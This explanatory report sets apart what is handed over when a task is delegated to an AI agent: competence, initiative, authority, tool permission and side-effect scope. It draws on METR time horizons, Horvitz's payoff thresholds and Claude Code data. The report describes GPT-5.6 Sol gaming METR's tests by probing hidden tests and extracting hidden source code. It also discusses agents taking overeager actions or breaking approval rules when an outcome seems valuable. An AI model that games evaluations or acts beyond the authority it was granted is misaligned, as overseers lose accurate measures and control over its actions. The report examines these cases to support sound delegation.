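# Competence, Initiative, Authority, Permission and Side-Effect Scope in Delegated AI Agents

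## What is handed over when a task is delegated

An AI agent is a computer program that uses a language model to carry out tasks by acting on other software. It may read files, run code, query a database or send messages. Organisations already use agents to process documents, answer customers and write software. Someone who gives an agent a task also passes on rights and limits that the request seldom spells out. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) likewise observe that delegation in general involves more than dividing up a job, because whoever delegates also assigns responsibility and authority, and someone has to answer for the outcome.

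### The model and the harness

A language model takes in text and produces text. On its own, it has no memory between calls and no loop, as Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) explains, and it stops after one answer. It cannot open a file, but it can write a request, in a fixed format, to run a particular function with particular inputs. The request is called a tool call, and the function, such as a database query, is called a tool. Other software has to read the request, run the function and return the result to the model as text.

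The software around the model is called the harness. Liu (2026), in *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness*, gives it four jobs: to mediate between the model's output and outside action, to keep state between model calls, to constrain which actions go ahead, and to hold memory, observations and the means of recovery outside the model. In a typical turn of the loop, the harness assembles a prompt from the instructions and the history so far, and the model answers with text, a tool call or both. The harness checks any tool call against its permission rules, then runs it, refuses it or asks a person. It adds the result to the history and calls the model again, until the task ends or the harness reaches a limit on the number of turns. The model therefore only proposes actions, and the harness can check each one before running it.

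"Harness" also has narrower meanings. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) uses it only for the software that runs the loop and calls the added tools and memory a "scaffold". Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) uses it for the instructions and guardrails, and lists tools and environment separately. The broad sense, everything in the agent except the model, is the most useful for discussing what an agent can do, because the parts succeed or fail together. Liu cites an early demonstration in which GPT-3.5, now a very old model, scored 48.1% on the HumanEval coding test, and 95.1% once developers had wrapped it in an iterative loop. The size of that gain is weak evidence about current models on long tasks, but it shows why testing only the model can give a badly wrong estimate of what the agent can do.

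### Agents, workflows and multi-agent systems

In a single agent, the model chooses its next step. Reid and colleagues describe a cycle of planning, acting and observing, and do not count a system without that cycle as an agent. They add that a verb like "plan" describes a pattern in the output and does not imply human-like understanding. In a workflow, a developer fixes the steps in code beforehand, and the model carries out some of them. When a program crashes, for example, a workflow might always pass the error log to a model for a summary and then file the summary as a ticket. An agent given the same log could open the code, try a change, run a test, see it fail and go back to the log. Liu reports that many production systems combine the two, with an agent working freely inside one step of a fixed sequence.

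In a multi-agent system, agents assign work to one another. Usually one agent, the orchestrator, splits up the task and hands pieces to sub-agents. Unlike a tool, a sub-agent can reason about its piece, call tools and bring in further sub-agents. Definitions also vary here. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* classifies the orchestrator pattern as a workflow, although the central model decides the subtasks as it goes. Reid and colleagues use a broader definition that includes any agents that can affect what the others do or know, even through a shared file. For delegation, the useful test is whether one agent assigns work to another, because at each handover somebody has to decide how much authority to give the recipient. Deliberately designed systems of this kind were still rare in the organisations that Reid and colleagues consulted in mid-2026, except in coding products.

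### The principal

The principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts and who can withdraw the task. Several other parties shape what the agent does. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues) distinguishes the developer who trains the model, the deployer who builds and runs the system around it, and the user who sets the goal for a particular run. In one hypothetical example, a user asks an assistant to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake, and the assistant buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan.

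Shavit and colleagues use the case of an assistant that misreads a request and buys a plane ticket to show how blame spreads across several parties. The developer could have made the model more reliable, the deployer could have stopped the assistant from acting without explicit approval, the user could have kept the power to make purchases, and the airline could have insisted on human consent. These remedies also address different things. A more reliable model has more skill, an approval step changes the software, and keeping the power to purchase withholds a right from the assistant. Withholding that right would make sense even if the assistant never misread a request.

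### An invented example: the sales report

In this invented example, a company runs a program every night that adds up sales and emails a report to 400 customers. One night the program fails because someone has renamed a database column from "amount" to "gross_amount" and the query still uses the old name. The table also has no figures for one day of the previous week. The company has an agent that receives alerts from its programs, can edit the code, and can read and write the database. If the program runs to the end, it sends the emails.

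Whether the agent can repair the query is a question of competence. It probably can if the failure comes from a renamed column, and testing it on many such failures would show how reliably. A good record on those tests would be little evidence of whether the agent can tell a plausible total from a wrong one.

An agent that begins a repair on seeing the alert is taking initiative, because nobody has asked for one tonight. The company might want the agent to start at once, to work out the cause and stop there, or to leave everything alone until the engineer on duty wakes up.

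If the agent does start and has a correct fix ready, the fix is still only a proposal until someone with decision authority accepts it. That could be the engineer who maintains the program, or the agent itself if the company has decided that small repairs don't need review by anyone else.

For the day with no data, the agent could interpolate, estimating the missing figures from the days on either side. Whether it may do so depends on its methodology authority, because interpolating is a choice about how to arrive at the number. An estimate might be acceptable in a trend chart but not in a report that customers use to check invoices.

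The new column name also raises the question of whether refunds reduce sales, since a gross figure normally does not subtract them. Deciding this requires product authority, because the decision determines what the company tells its customers "sales" means, and the agent cannot find the answer by reading the code. Anthropic makes a similar distinction among the things an agent's plan did not foresee. The agent can resolve some by looking up information, but others are questions of preference or intent "that only the user can settle".

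Tool permission covers which accounts the agent can use. Its database account has write access, so the software would let it enter figures for the empty day, or rename the column back and break whatever now depends on the new name. The company may have opened that account months ago for a different job.

Whether the 400 emails may go out depends on the side-effect scope, the set of changes, disclosures and costs that the company accepts while the agent does its work. The agent can send them without an email tool by rerunning the program. Its reach, meaning every effect it could cause directly or through other programs and people, therefore includes those emails even though they don't appear in its list of tools. Tomašev and colleagues give sending an external email as an example of an irreversible side effect, along with deleting a database and executing a financial trade, and they want tighter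 authority over such tasks than over drafting the email.

A company can answer these questions in almost any combination. For example, it could let the agent start immediately and approve its own one-line fix, but forbid the rerun until a person has looked at the totals.

### Definitions

The table lists each property, the party that sets it, and a way to check it. Methodology and product authority have separate rows because different people often hold them.

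| Property | Definition | Who sets it | How to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | How reliably a model with its harness completes a given kind of task | Nobody by decree; it results from the model, the harness and the task | Run repeated trials on tasks of that kind |
| Initiative | Starting an action or a new sub-goal without a request for it at that moment | Training and harness shape the tendency; the principal sets the allowance | Record what the agent starts unasked and compare it with the allowance |
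| Decision authority | The right to settle a question so that others treat it as settled | The principal, or someone to whom the principal has passed the right | Find the grant: who gave it, to whom, for which questions |
| Methodology authority | Decision authority over how to produce a result, including what counts as evidence or a passed test | The principal, often through a technical lead | Find the grant, and look for choices of method in the agent's record |
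| Product authority | Decision authority over what the result should be and whom it should serve | The principal, often through the owner of the product | Find the grant, and look for changes in what the result means to its readers |
| Tool permission | What the harness or another system technically allows an agent to call, read or change | Whoever configures the harness, the accounts and the connected systems | Read the configuration and attempt the call in a test |
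| Reach | Every effect an agent could in fact cause, directly or through other programs and people | Nobody sets it as a whole; it follows from permissions and from what connected systems do | Trace what each permitted action sets off, and try it in an isolated copy |
| Side-effect scope | The set of changes, disclosures and costs that the principal accepts during the task | The principal | Compare the state before and after the task with what the principal accepted |

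### Facts, settings and rules

Competence and reach are facts that people can be wrong about, and a test can correct the mistake. Tool permission is a technical setting that someone chose, and the software applies it even if the choice was careless. Decision authority and side-effect scope are rules made by someone entitled to make them, and they still apply when an agent breaks them.

Evidence about an agent's competence, initiative, authority, permission or side-effect scope is weak evidence about the other four. A hundred clean repairs show that an agent can mend queries, and they may be an excellent reason to let it approve its own repairs, but the company still has to grant it that authority. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, argues that neither technical capability nor access is enough to justify delegation, and compares the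 agent with an employee. An employee may be able to do something and have clearance to do it, but still hold back because the circumstances call for a second opinion. Organisations rely on that restraint and on what supports it, such as professional duty and the fear of losing a job. Agents lack these supports. The argument is based on how organisations work, and Shajari's tests, which cover one simulated trading system, do not measure how often an agent fails to hold back.

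*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by analysing risk. Technical access can exceed authorisation, so an assessment has to cover both what a system is authorised to do and what it can cause. In the example, write access to the database is a technical setting, and an agent, or an engineer reading its log the next morning, would be wrong to treat it as consent to fill in the empty day. Real incidents show the same confusion. The word "autonomy" is unhelpful here because people use it for several of these properties at once. *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (2026), on supply chains, warns against equating autonomy with delegated decision authority. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) uses no single autonomy score and instead considers whether a system can show adequate competence, stay within a bounded authorisation, expose its side effects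 and return to a safe state when its assumptions fail.

*Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) lists authority among an agent's "faculties", beside its aptitudes, and calls it the institutional dimension of agency. Authority is an unusual faculty, though, because the company can withdraw it without changing the agent or how well it repairs queries.

Methodology and product authority are both decision authority, divided by subject, so they are rules too. Initiative is partly a tendency and partly a rule. The tendency is how readily an agent starts things unasked or stops to ask, which anyone with the logs can measure. Anthropic reports, for example, that its model Claude checks in with users about twice as often on complex tasks as on simple ones. The rule is how much the agent may start, which the principal can decide without approving every step. *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) points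 out that institutions already delegate by approving rules, and proposes the same for agents, which would act within agreed limits, ask at the edge of them, and escalate or abstain beyond them.

Developers can turn some rules into settings. In Anthropic's products, a user can mark an action as always allowed, in need of approval, or blocked. The company in the example could enforce its rule about the emails by requiring approval for the rerun, but somebody has to state the rule first. Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma (2026), in *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary*, criticize current practice for burying these decisions in prompts and tool descriptions. They want a written specification of what an agent may do, to which resources, under whose authority, and when control returns to a person. For an agent that helps to discharge hospital patients, they would let it read charts freely and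 draft instructions for a clinician to approve, but never sign the discharge order. Two experienced practitioners advised on the scheme, but nobody has yet validated it on real projects.

Other rules are hard to turn into permissions. To fix the column name, the agent needs permission to edit the query, but the same permission lets it subtract refunds. A harness that checks only whether the agent may edit the file will allow both changes.

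## Task competence and how it is measured

The agent in the sales-report example can probably repair a query after someone renames a column. To measure this, the company has to specify the kind of task, the harness, the success rate it needs, and the rule for scoring a run. For example, it could test whether the agent, with its present harness, repairs such queries successfully in at least 95% of trials, where success means that the new totals match a copy that an engineer has checked by hand.

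An agent's skill varies by task, even within one job. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's own agents, working unaided on its research tasks, succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs (the long computations that produce a model) and 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that serve finished models.

The harness can also affect a model's score. When METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, moved its tests to a new software system, it compared five models on the same tasks under both systems. GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher under the old one, although the difference nearly vanished on a larger set of tasks. The effect can be much larger, as in Liu's example of GPT-3.5, whose coding score almost doubled inside a loop.

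The higher the required success rate, the more testing the company needs. If the agent makes 100 repairs without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. To show a failure rate below 1%, the company would need about 300 repairs in a row without a failure.

The scoring rule settles which runs count as successes, including runs that reach the right answer by a route nobody intended.

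### METR's time horizon

METR measures competence by the length of the tasks a model can complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) defined a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the current procedure, which uses tasks mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

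METR first finds out how long each task takes a person. It pays professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt the task as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agent. The task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, so one success in 2 hours and another in 8 would make it a 4-hour task. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses expert estimates or times from its quality checks.

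The agent then attempts every task six times. Software scores the runs, and human reviewers check any that look like cheating. For each model METR fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve, which predicts success from the logarithm of the human time, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains. One way to write such a curve is:

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here P(t) is the predicted chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the 50% horizon (the task length at which that chance is one half), and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon, where the chance is 0.8, is h divided by 4^(1/b). The steeper the curve, the closer together the two horizons are.

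A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, though it is often misread as how long the agent can work alone. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. An agent's chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A company cannot tell from the horizon alone which of these groups its own task belongs to.

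The human completion times behind METR's time horizons are a weak point. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) finds that a systematic error in these times as large as the spread between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and that accounting for failed human attempts raises them by 28–47%. The rate at which horizons double changed by less than 10% in every variation. The trend across models is therefore more reliable than the horizon for any one model, which is the figure someone needs when deciding whether to delegate a task.

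Equal proportional increases in the time tasks take humans do not correspond to equal increases in difficulty for models. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for models. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

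### What higher reliability costs

METR added Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, to its chart in May 2026. The model's 50% horizon is at least 16 hours, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives its 80% horizon as 4 hours. If the horizons were exactly 16 and 4 hours, b would be 1, and extrapolating from these two rough points would give a 90% horizon of about 1 hour 47 minutes and a 99% horizon of about 10 minutes. METR publishes no 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more tasks, and very short ones, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

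The 16-hour figure is uncertain. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and The Decoder notes that only five of the 228 tasks are that long. When METR released the set in January 2026, it had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and it used estimates for the rest.

In November METR published new measurements by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, the update adds tasks far longer than the old ones and more open-ended work. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but models remained weaker at tasks that call for judgement than at coding.

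Horizons are also shorter outside the test suite. Naam estimates that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about nine minutes in Google's internal work and 16 minutes in OpenAI's. The OpenAI figure includes his upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools. Part of the gap arises because METR bases task length on contractors who are new to each project and need longer than someone who knows it. Internal work is also messier, and METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks. Their performance also dropped substantially when METR scored the work as a whole instead of by algorithm. OpenAI's own estimate is 46% success on tasks of two to four hours, so an agent can complete almost half of the tasks that take about three hours and still reach 80% only on tasks of a few minutes.

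Time horizons measured on software tasks are a poor guide to horizons in other fields. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to areas such as self-driving and computer use. Horizons in these areas followed similar trends but differed in length, and METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude.

### Three scores from one set of runs

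An evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by METR (2026) in June shows how much can depend on the scoring rule. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using strategies that the task disallows, to get a better score. In one task the model packed exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests, and in another it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same harness. It then calculated the 50% horizon in three ways:

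| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not reported |

The highest figure is more than twenty times the lowest, and the model did nothing different. Only the rule about allowed means changed.

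Each rule is also a flawed measure of skill. Counting cheating runs as failures can understate the model's skill, because it might have been able to solve those tasks honestly. Discarding the runs avoids that problem, but it left METR without data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. Counting them as successes mixes skill at the task with skill at beating the test. METR calls none of the three figures a robust measurement. It judged that the model was not significantly ahead of the state of the art, but based this instead on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI had supplied.

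A different kind of job would call for a different rule. A company that hires an agent to look for security holes may want it to extract hidden source code. A competence score therefore reflects a judgement about which means are acceptable, even if nobody wrote that judgement down. For instance, a test that checks only the requested result will also pass a run in which the agent changed something outside the task.

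### Task complexity under the name of autonomy

Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, measure competence without using human completion times, which they think reflect differences between people as well as task difficulty. They took the available records of agents' runs on 43 benchmarks and grouped low-level actions, such as clicks, into steps that each have a goal. They define a task's complexity as the number of its smallest steps. As a check, they had a language model compare tasks from neighbouring complexity levels, and it picked the higher-level task as more complex in 82.6% of cases. This is moderate support for the measure, because it relies on one model's reading of task descriptions.

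They then define an agent's autonomy as the highest complexity at which its success rate reaches a chosen threshold:

Autonomy = max { k : SR(k) ≥ H }

SR(k) is the success rate on tasks with k steps, and H is the threshold. Suppose an agent succeeds on 95% of two-step tasks, 85% of four-step tasks and 60% of six-step tasks. Its autonomy is 4 with a threshold of 80% and 2 with a threshold of 90%. The formula also in effect assumes that success falls steadily as tasks get longer. An agent that failed most three-step tasks but passed enough five-step ones to meet the threshold would score 5.

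Step count is useful for comparing kinds of work. Wang and colleagues found that in software engineering, where agents do best, success still drops sharply as complexity rises. Outside computing, business and office work, the benchmarks contain few tasks of more than six steps, so there is little evidence on whether the same happens there. Step count leaves out how much the steps depend on one another and whether the environment changes during the work. Wang and colleagues say both are hard to estimate from task descriptions.

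The score's omissions matter more for delegation. It does not cover whether the agent may begin without a request, whether someone must approve its result, or what else it changes while working. The agent's "autonomy" score would be the same whether the sales company required approval for every step of a repair or for none. Wang and colleagues accurately describe the measure as a capability boundary, but they also offer it as a way to decide at which autonomy level an agent should operate, where "autonomy" means a setting that somebody chooses. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) uses the word in a third sense, the capacity to operate without external guidance. "Competence at a given complexity" would be a clearer name for the quantity in the formula.

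### Competence at knowing one's limits

An agent can be good at a task but bad at telling when it has failed. Suppose one agent repairs 90 queries out of 100 and flags nine of its ten failures, while another repairs 97 and flags none. The second has the better success rate, but it leaves three wrong repairs that look finished, while the first leaves one. For a report that goes out overnight, the first may be the safer choice if it doesn't also flag dozens of good repairs.

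Evidence about this kind of competence is thin. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that apparently complete work can contain mistakes that take people substantial effort to correct. This is a reason not to treat an agent's claim that it has finished as proof, but the article gives no figure for how often such mistakes occur. Some tests of tool use come a little closer to measuring this competence. Lassiter and Bent describe one that counts a response as correct if the task needed no tool call and the agent made none. However, recognising that a tool is unnecessary is much easier than recognising that one's own answer is wrong.

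Noticing ambiguity is a separate skill, and METR's main test suite can hardly measure it because METR writes the tasks to be well specified. The suite also provides little evidence of how well models predict consequences. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's own list of ways the tasks differ from real work, which includes that very few of them penalise mistakes and that automatic scoring reduces the need for value judgements. The November update includes work that needs judgement. Newsroom America reports that in one task models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Both results concern judgement about a subject, but an agent might judge a subject badly and know that it does.

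The company could test these skills directly. It could compare the repairs the agent reports as successful with those an engineer finds correct. It could include requests with two reasonable readings, such as one for a "gross_amount" column in a report that has always subtracted refunds, and record whether the agent points out the ambiguity. It could also ask the agent to list every effect of rerunning the program before rerunning it in an isolated copy. An agent that writes a perfect query but leaves the 400 emails off its list is competent at the repair but not at predicting its effects.

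### Using competence in delegation

Measured competence should still influence what people delegate. A principal who ignores it will hand over work that the agent often gets wrong and keep work that it does reliably. Wang and colleagues propose that users identify the kind of task, choose a success threshold, and look up how agents perform at the task's level of complexity. If agents fall below the threshold, the user splits the task into simpler pieces, although errors can compound across them. OpenAI's figures suggest a similar division of labour, with light checks on agents that monitor training runs and close review of the serving code that agents write.

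The success rate an agent needs depends on how its work will be used, so running more trials can't determine it. A 95% success rate may be excellent for a draft that an engineer will read in the morning, but for a report that goes straight to customers every night, it means a wrong report about every three weeks. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the company has promised its customers and how much a mistake would harm them.

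An agent's competence at a task also doesn't determine whether it is allowed to do that task. A supplier could run the same model in the same harness and get the same score on the same repairs, but the supplier's agent would have no right to access or change the company's code.

The GPT-5.6 Sol result shows another, more basic problem with deriving an agent's authority from a score. METR had to decide which methods to allow before it could calculate the time horizon, and it was entitled to decide that for its own tests. The company must likewise decide which methods the agent may use to repair its sales report before it can count any repair as a success.

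## Initiative and the choice to act, ask or wait

In the plainest sense, an agent takes initiative when it begins a task without a request, as the agent in the sales-report example does if it starts a repair when the alert arrives. People also use the word for two things an agent does during a task. It may add a sub-goal, such as repairing a second report that reads the same renamed column. It may also choose how to handle a question it cannot settle, such as whether refunds reduce sales, by either asking the engineer or continuing on an unstated assumption.

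An agent can be forward in one of these ways and reserved in the others. A coding assistant that starts only when someone types a request may still rewrite files that nobody mentioned. An agent that watches for alerts and starts work on its own may make only the repair an alert calls for and ask about everything else. A company that tells an agent to "be proactive" might therefore mean that it should start work when an alert arrives, fix whatever problems it finds along the way, or speak up sooner. An agent that wrongly assumes it should fix whatever it finds may take overeager actions, which go beyond what a harmless request authorised.

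### The activation problem

The activation problem, as Ferreira (2026) calls it in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, is deciding whether to act, when and in what form. For example, a personal agent might notice three things within a few minutes: a critical warning from a system at work, a burst of messages about a school event, and a health alert because its user has not moved for hours. The warning comes first, the health alert can wait for a pause, and the agent can summarise the messages later. If the messages said that a child was on the way to hospital, the order would change. An agent that interrupted the user three times would be handling the situation badly, even though it had noticed everything.

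Ferreira separates commanded, triggered and proactive behaviour. To command an agent, someone with authority over it must tell it to act now. An alert that reads "nightly report failed" is not a command, because it only conveys information. A standing instruction to keep the report running is not a command either, because it authorises repairs without ordering one tonight. If the harness launches the same repair after every alert, the repair is triggered, and the developer who set this up decided in advance whether and when it would happen. If the alert only wakes the agent, which then judges whether to start the repair, the repair is proactive.

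For proactive behaviour, Ferreira proposes an "activation gate". The agent holds standing commitments, most of them dormant at any moment. When something happens, it appraises the situation by considering:

- how urgent the matter is, and what harm would follow from doing nothing
- how risky or irreversible an action would be
- how socially or emotionally sensitive the matter is
- what an interruption would cost the principal
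- how close an action would come to the limits of the agent's authority
- how uncertain the agent is

From this appraisal the agent works out, for each commitment that the situation calls on, how ready that commitment is to become behaviour. Commitment i passes the gate when

λᵢ > ϑ

Here λᵢ is the readiness of the commitment and ϑ is a threshold that depends on context. Urgency and likely harm lower the threshold, and the other considerations in the list raise it. When several commitments pass, a priority rule selects one. In the sales example, the customers' need for the report by morning would lower the threshold, and the chance of sending 400 wrong emails would raise it.

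Passing the gate means only that the agent must make a decision. It then chooses among the behaviours its rules permit, which always include waiting, monitoring and doing nothing. Ferreira therefore distinguishes an agent that has not passed the gate, and so has selected no behaviour, from one that has passed it and decided to hold back. The two look the same from outside, so Ferreira wants the agent's record to show which one occurred. An engineer who finds the report still broken in the morning would want to know whether the agent judged that the repair could wait or never got as far as a decision.

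The paper is theoretical and reports no experiments. It leaves developers to define the functions that compute readiness and the bar, so two developers could follow it and build agents that behave in opposite ways in the same situation. Ferreira points out that because urgency lowers the bar, an attacker who can make a message look urgent can make the agent readier to act. In the example, anyone able to write the text of an alert could do this.

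### Horvitz's threshold

Ferreira builds on older work about when software should interrupt people. In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, Horvitz (1999) studied systems in which a person and a program can each take the next step. His test system, LookOut, read the email a user had just opened and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. It could then do nothing, ask the user, or open the calendar and fill in an appointment.

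The rule compares expected payoffs. Let p be the probability that the user has the goal in question, G. Acting is A, not acting is ¬A, and u is the payoff, or utility, of each combination:

Expected payoff of acting = p · u(A, G) + (1 − p) · u(A, ¬G)

Expected payoff of not acting = p · u(¬A, G) + (1 − p) · u(¬A, ¬G)

The system should act when the first sum is larger. The threshold p\* is the probability at which the two are equal. Solving for it gives

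p\* = C / (B + C)

where B = u(A, G) − u(¬A, G), the gain from acting when the user wants the action, and C = u(¬A, ¬G) − u(A, ¬G), the loss from acting when the user does not. Horvitz puts the payoffs on a scale from zero to one, but any consistent scale gives the same threshold.

Suppose the agent has repaired the query and is deciding whether to rerun the program, which would send the 400 emails. In this invented example, a rerun has a value of 10 if the company wants it and −40 if it does not, and waiting has a value of 0 either way. The threshold is 40 / (10 + 40) = 0.8, so the agent should rerun the program only if it is more than 80% sure that the company wants this. If the program could save the report as a draft without sending it, an unwanted rerun might have a value of −5, and the threshold would be 5 / (10 + 5), or one third. The threshold is lower because an unwanted rerun would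 do less harm, while the agent's skill and its information about the company's wishes are the same in both cases.

Waiting can also do harm. If customers need the report by six in the morning and missing that deadline counts as a loss of 20, then acting is better than waiting by 30 when the company wants the rerun, and the threshold for sending falls from 0.8 to 40/70, or about 0.57. Horvitz makes the same point about users in a hurry, and adds that the threshold should rise when the user is deep in another task, because an unwanted action then does more damage.

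A question adds a third choice. Suppose that asking costs 1 and always gets a correct answer, after which the agent does what the company wants:

| Choice | Payoff if the company wants the rerun | Payoff if it does not | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ask, then follow the answer | 9 | −1 | 10p − 1 |
| Rerun without asking | 10 | −40 | 50p − 40 |

Waiting is best when p is below 0.1, asking from 0.1 to 0.975, and rerunning without asking above 0.975. The upper limit is so high because one unwanted rerun is as bad as 40 questions, so asking is better than rerunning without asking whenever the chance of an unwanted rerun is greater than 1 in 40. With the draft version, the agent should ask only when p is between 0.1 and 0.8.

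The range in which asking is best shrinks as the loss from asking grows. If asking means waking an engineer, a loss of 8 or more, the range disappears for the full rerun, and the agent again chooses between acting and not acting at the 0.8 threshold. An engineer who approves everything gives the agent no information, so asking has the same result as rerunning at once, with the added loss from asking. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how frequent prompts produce this habitual approval.

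LookOut shows that a developer can build the rule into a working program, but Horvitz reports no trial of whether its thresholds served users better than a simpler rule. The payoffs are also hard to know. LookOut had default payoffs and let users change them or set the two thresholds directly. Its probabilities came from a classifier that Horvitz's team trained on about 1,000 emails, half of them relevant to the calendar. An agent that meets a new kind of failure has no comparable set of past cases, and an overconfident estimate can lead it to act when asking would be better. Suppose it is 98% sure that the company wants a rerun, but the company wants only 85% of such reruns. The agent will go ahead without asking, for an average payoff of 2.5, when asking would have averaged 7.5.

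### A worthwhile action may still be unauthorised

If the probability that the company wants the program rerun is 0.99, rerunning it has an expected payoff of 9.5, against 8.9 for asking. But the company may have decided that nobody reruns it until a person has looked at the totals. The agent then has no right to go ahead, because even a good estimate of what the company wants doesn't give it the authority to decide.

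A developer might try to write the rule into the payoffs by subtracting 1,000 for any rerun before a person has looked at the totals. If a wanted rerun is worth only 10, the agent would never break the rule, however sure it was that the company wanted one. But if the agent came to value the rerun at 2,000, perhaps because a large contract seemed to depend on the report, and was nearly sure that the company wanted it, breaking the rule would have a higher expected payoff than waiting. It is safer to rule out forbidden actions first and then compare the payoffs of those that remain, as Ferreira proposes. In the example, the agent could then wait, ask, or perhaps save a draft.

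The problem hardly arose for LookOut, whose typical mistake was an unwanted question or calendar window that the user could dismiss. A threshold can also become part of a grant of authority. If the company tells the agent that it may send the report whenever it is at least 98% sure, the agent has permission to act on its own estimate. An agent that calculated the same 98% threshold for itself would not have that permission, because the company had not granted it.

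### Help that goes beyond the request

Payoffs alone also cannot determine how far an agent may depart from a request. Cristiano Castelfranchi and Rino Falcone, who developed a theory of delegation between agents, distinguish literal help, help beyond the request, and help that departs from it. Suppose the engineer has asked the agent to repair the query by using the new column name. Making only that edit is literal help. If the agent also repairs a second report with the same fault, it goes beyond the request. If it leaves the query alone and restores the column's old name in the database, it departs from the request, even though the sales report will run again.

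An agent can sometimes help most by departing from a request. The engineer may not know that five other programs still use the old column name and that restoring it would fix all six. But the colleague who renamed the column may have had good reasons, and other software may already depend on the new name. The agent often cannot tell which is the case, and the better its alternative looks, the more tempting it is to go ahead.

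OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, states that a model should consider the user's long-term goals but must not pursue goals on its own in ways not "directly stated or logically dictated by the instructions". If a user has trouble with a colleague, for example, the model may suggest how to approach the colleague but may not send the colleague a message itself. The user and the model should also share an understanding of which sub-goals the model may pursue, which side effects are acceptable and when it must stop to ask. The model must keep to that agreement even when stepping outside it seems to be in the user's best interest. If a wider scope would give a much better result, the model should say so and seek approval.

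Under this rule, the agent can make the edit and look up the new column name, which the edit requires. It can tell the engineer about the second report and the case for restoring the old name, but it needs approval before changing that report or restoring the name. Waiting for approval loses some time when the engineer would have agreed anyway, and more if the agent has to wait until morning.

The phrase "logically dictated" leaves some cases open. The request does not strictly require the agent to test its edit on a copy of the database, but most engineers would expect a test, and some would call the repair unfinished without one. Elsewhere in the same document, OpenAI tells models to consider plausible implicit goals and fill in missing details. Developers and users can resolve much of this ambiguity by stating the scope in advance. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully behave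 as the document describes, so the rule is a poor guide to how often they add goals of their own.

### Evidence on when agents ask

The largest body of evidence on how often agents ask comes from one product, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) analyses its use in late 2025 and early 2026. Across 500,000 interactive sessions, Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. People also interrupted Claude more often on complex tasks, but the increase was smaller.

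Anthropic then used Claude to sort the reasons for stopping in a sample of 500,000 completed turns. The third column below adds what the agent was missing in each case.

| Why Claude stopped | Share | What it lacked |
|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | A preference, or the authority to choose |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Facts |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | The meaning of the request |
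| To request credentials or access | 12% | Tool permission |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | Authority, or confirmation of it |

Only the third row is clarification in the narrow sense. A more capable model might need fewer stops of the second kind, because it could find more of the facts itself, but it would still need people to issue passwords and give approvals. An agent that asks fewer questions may therefore have become better at its job, received more rights from its users, or started to guess.

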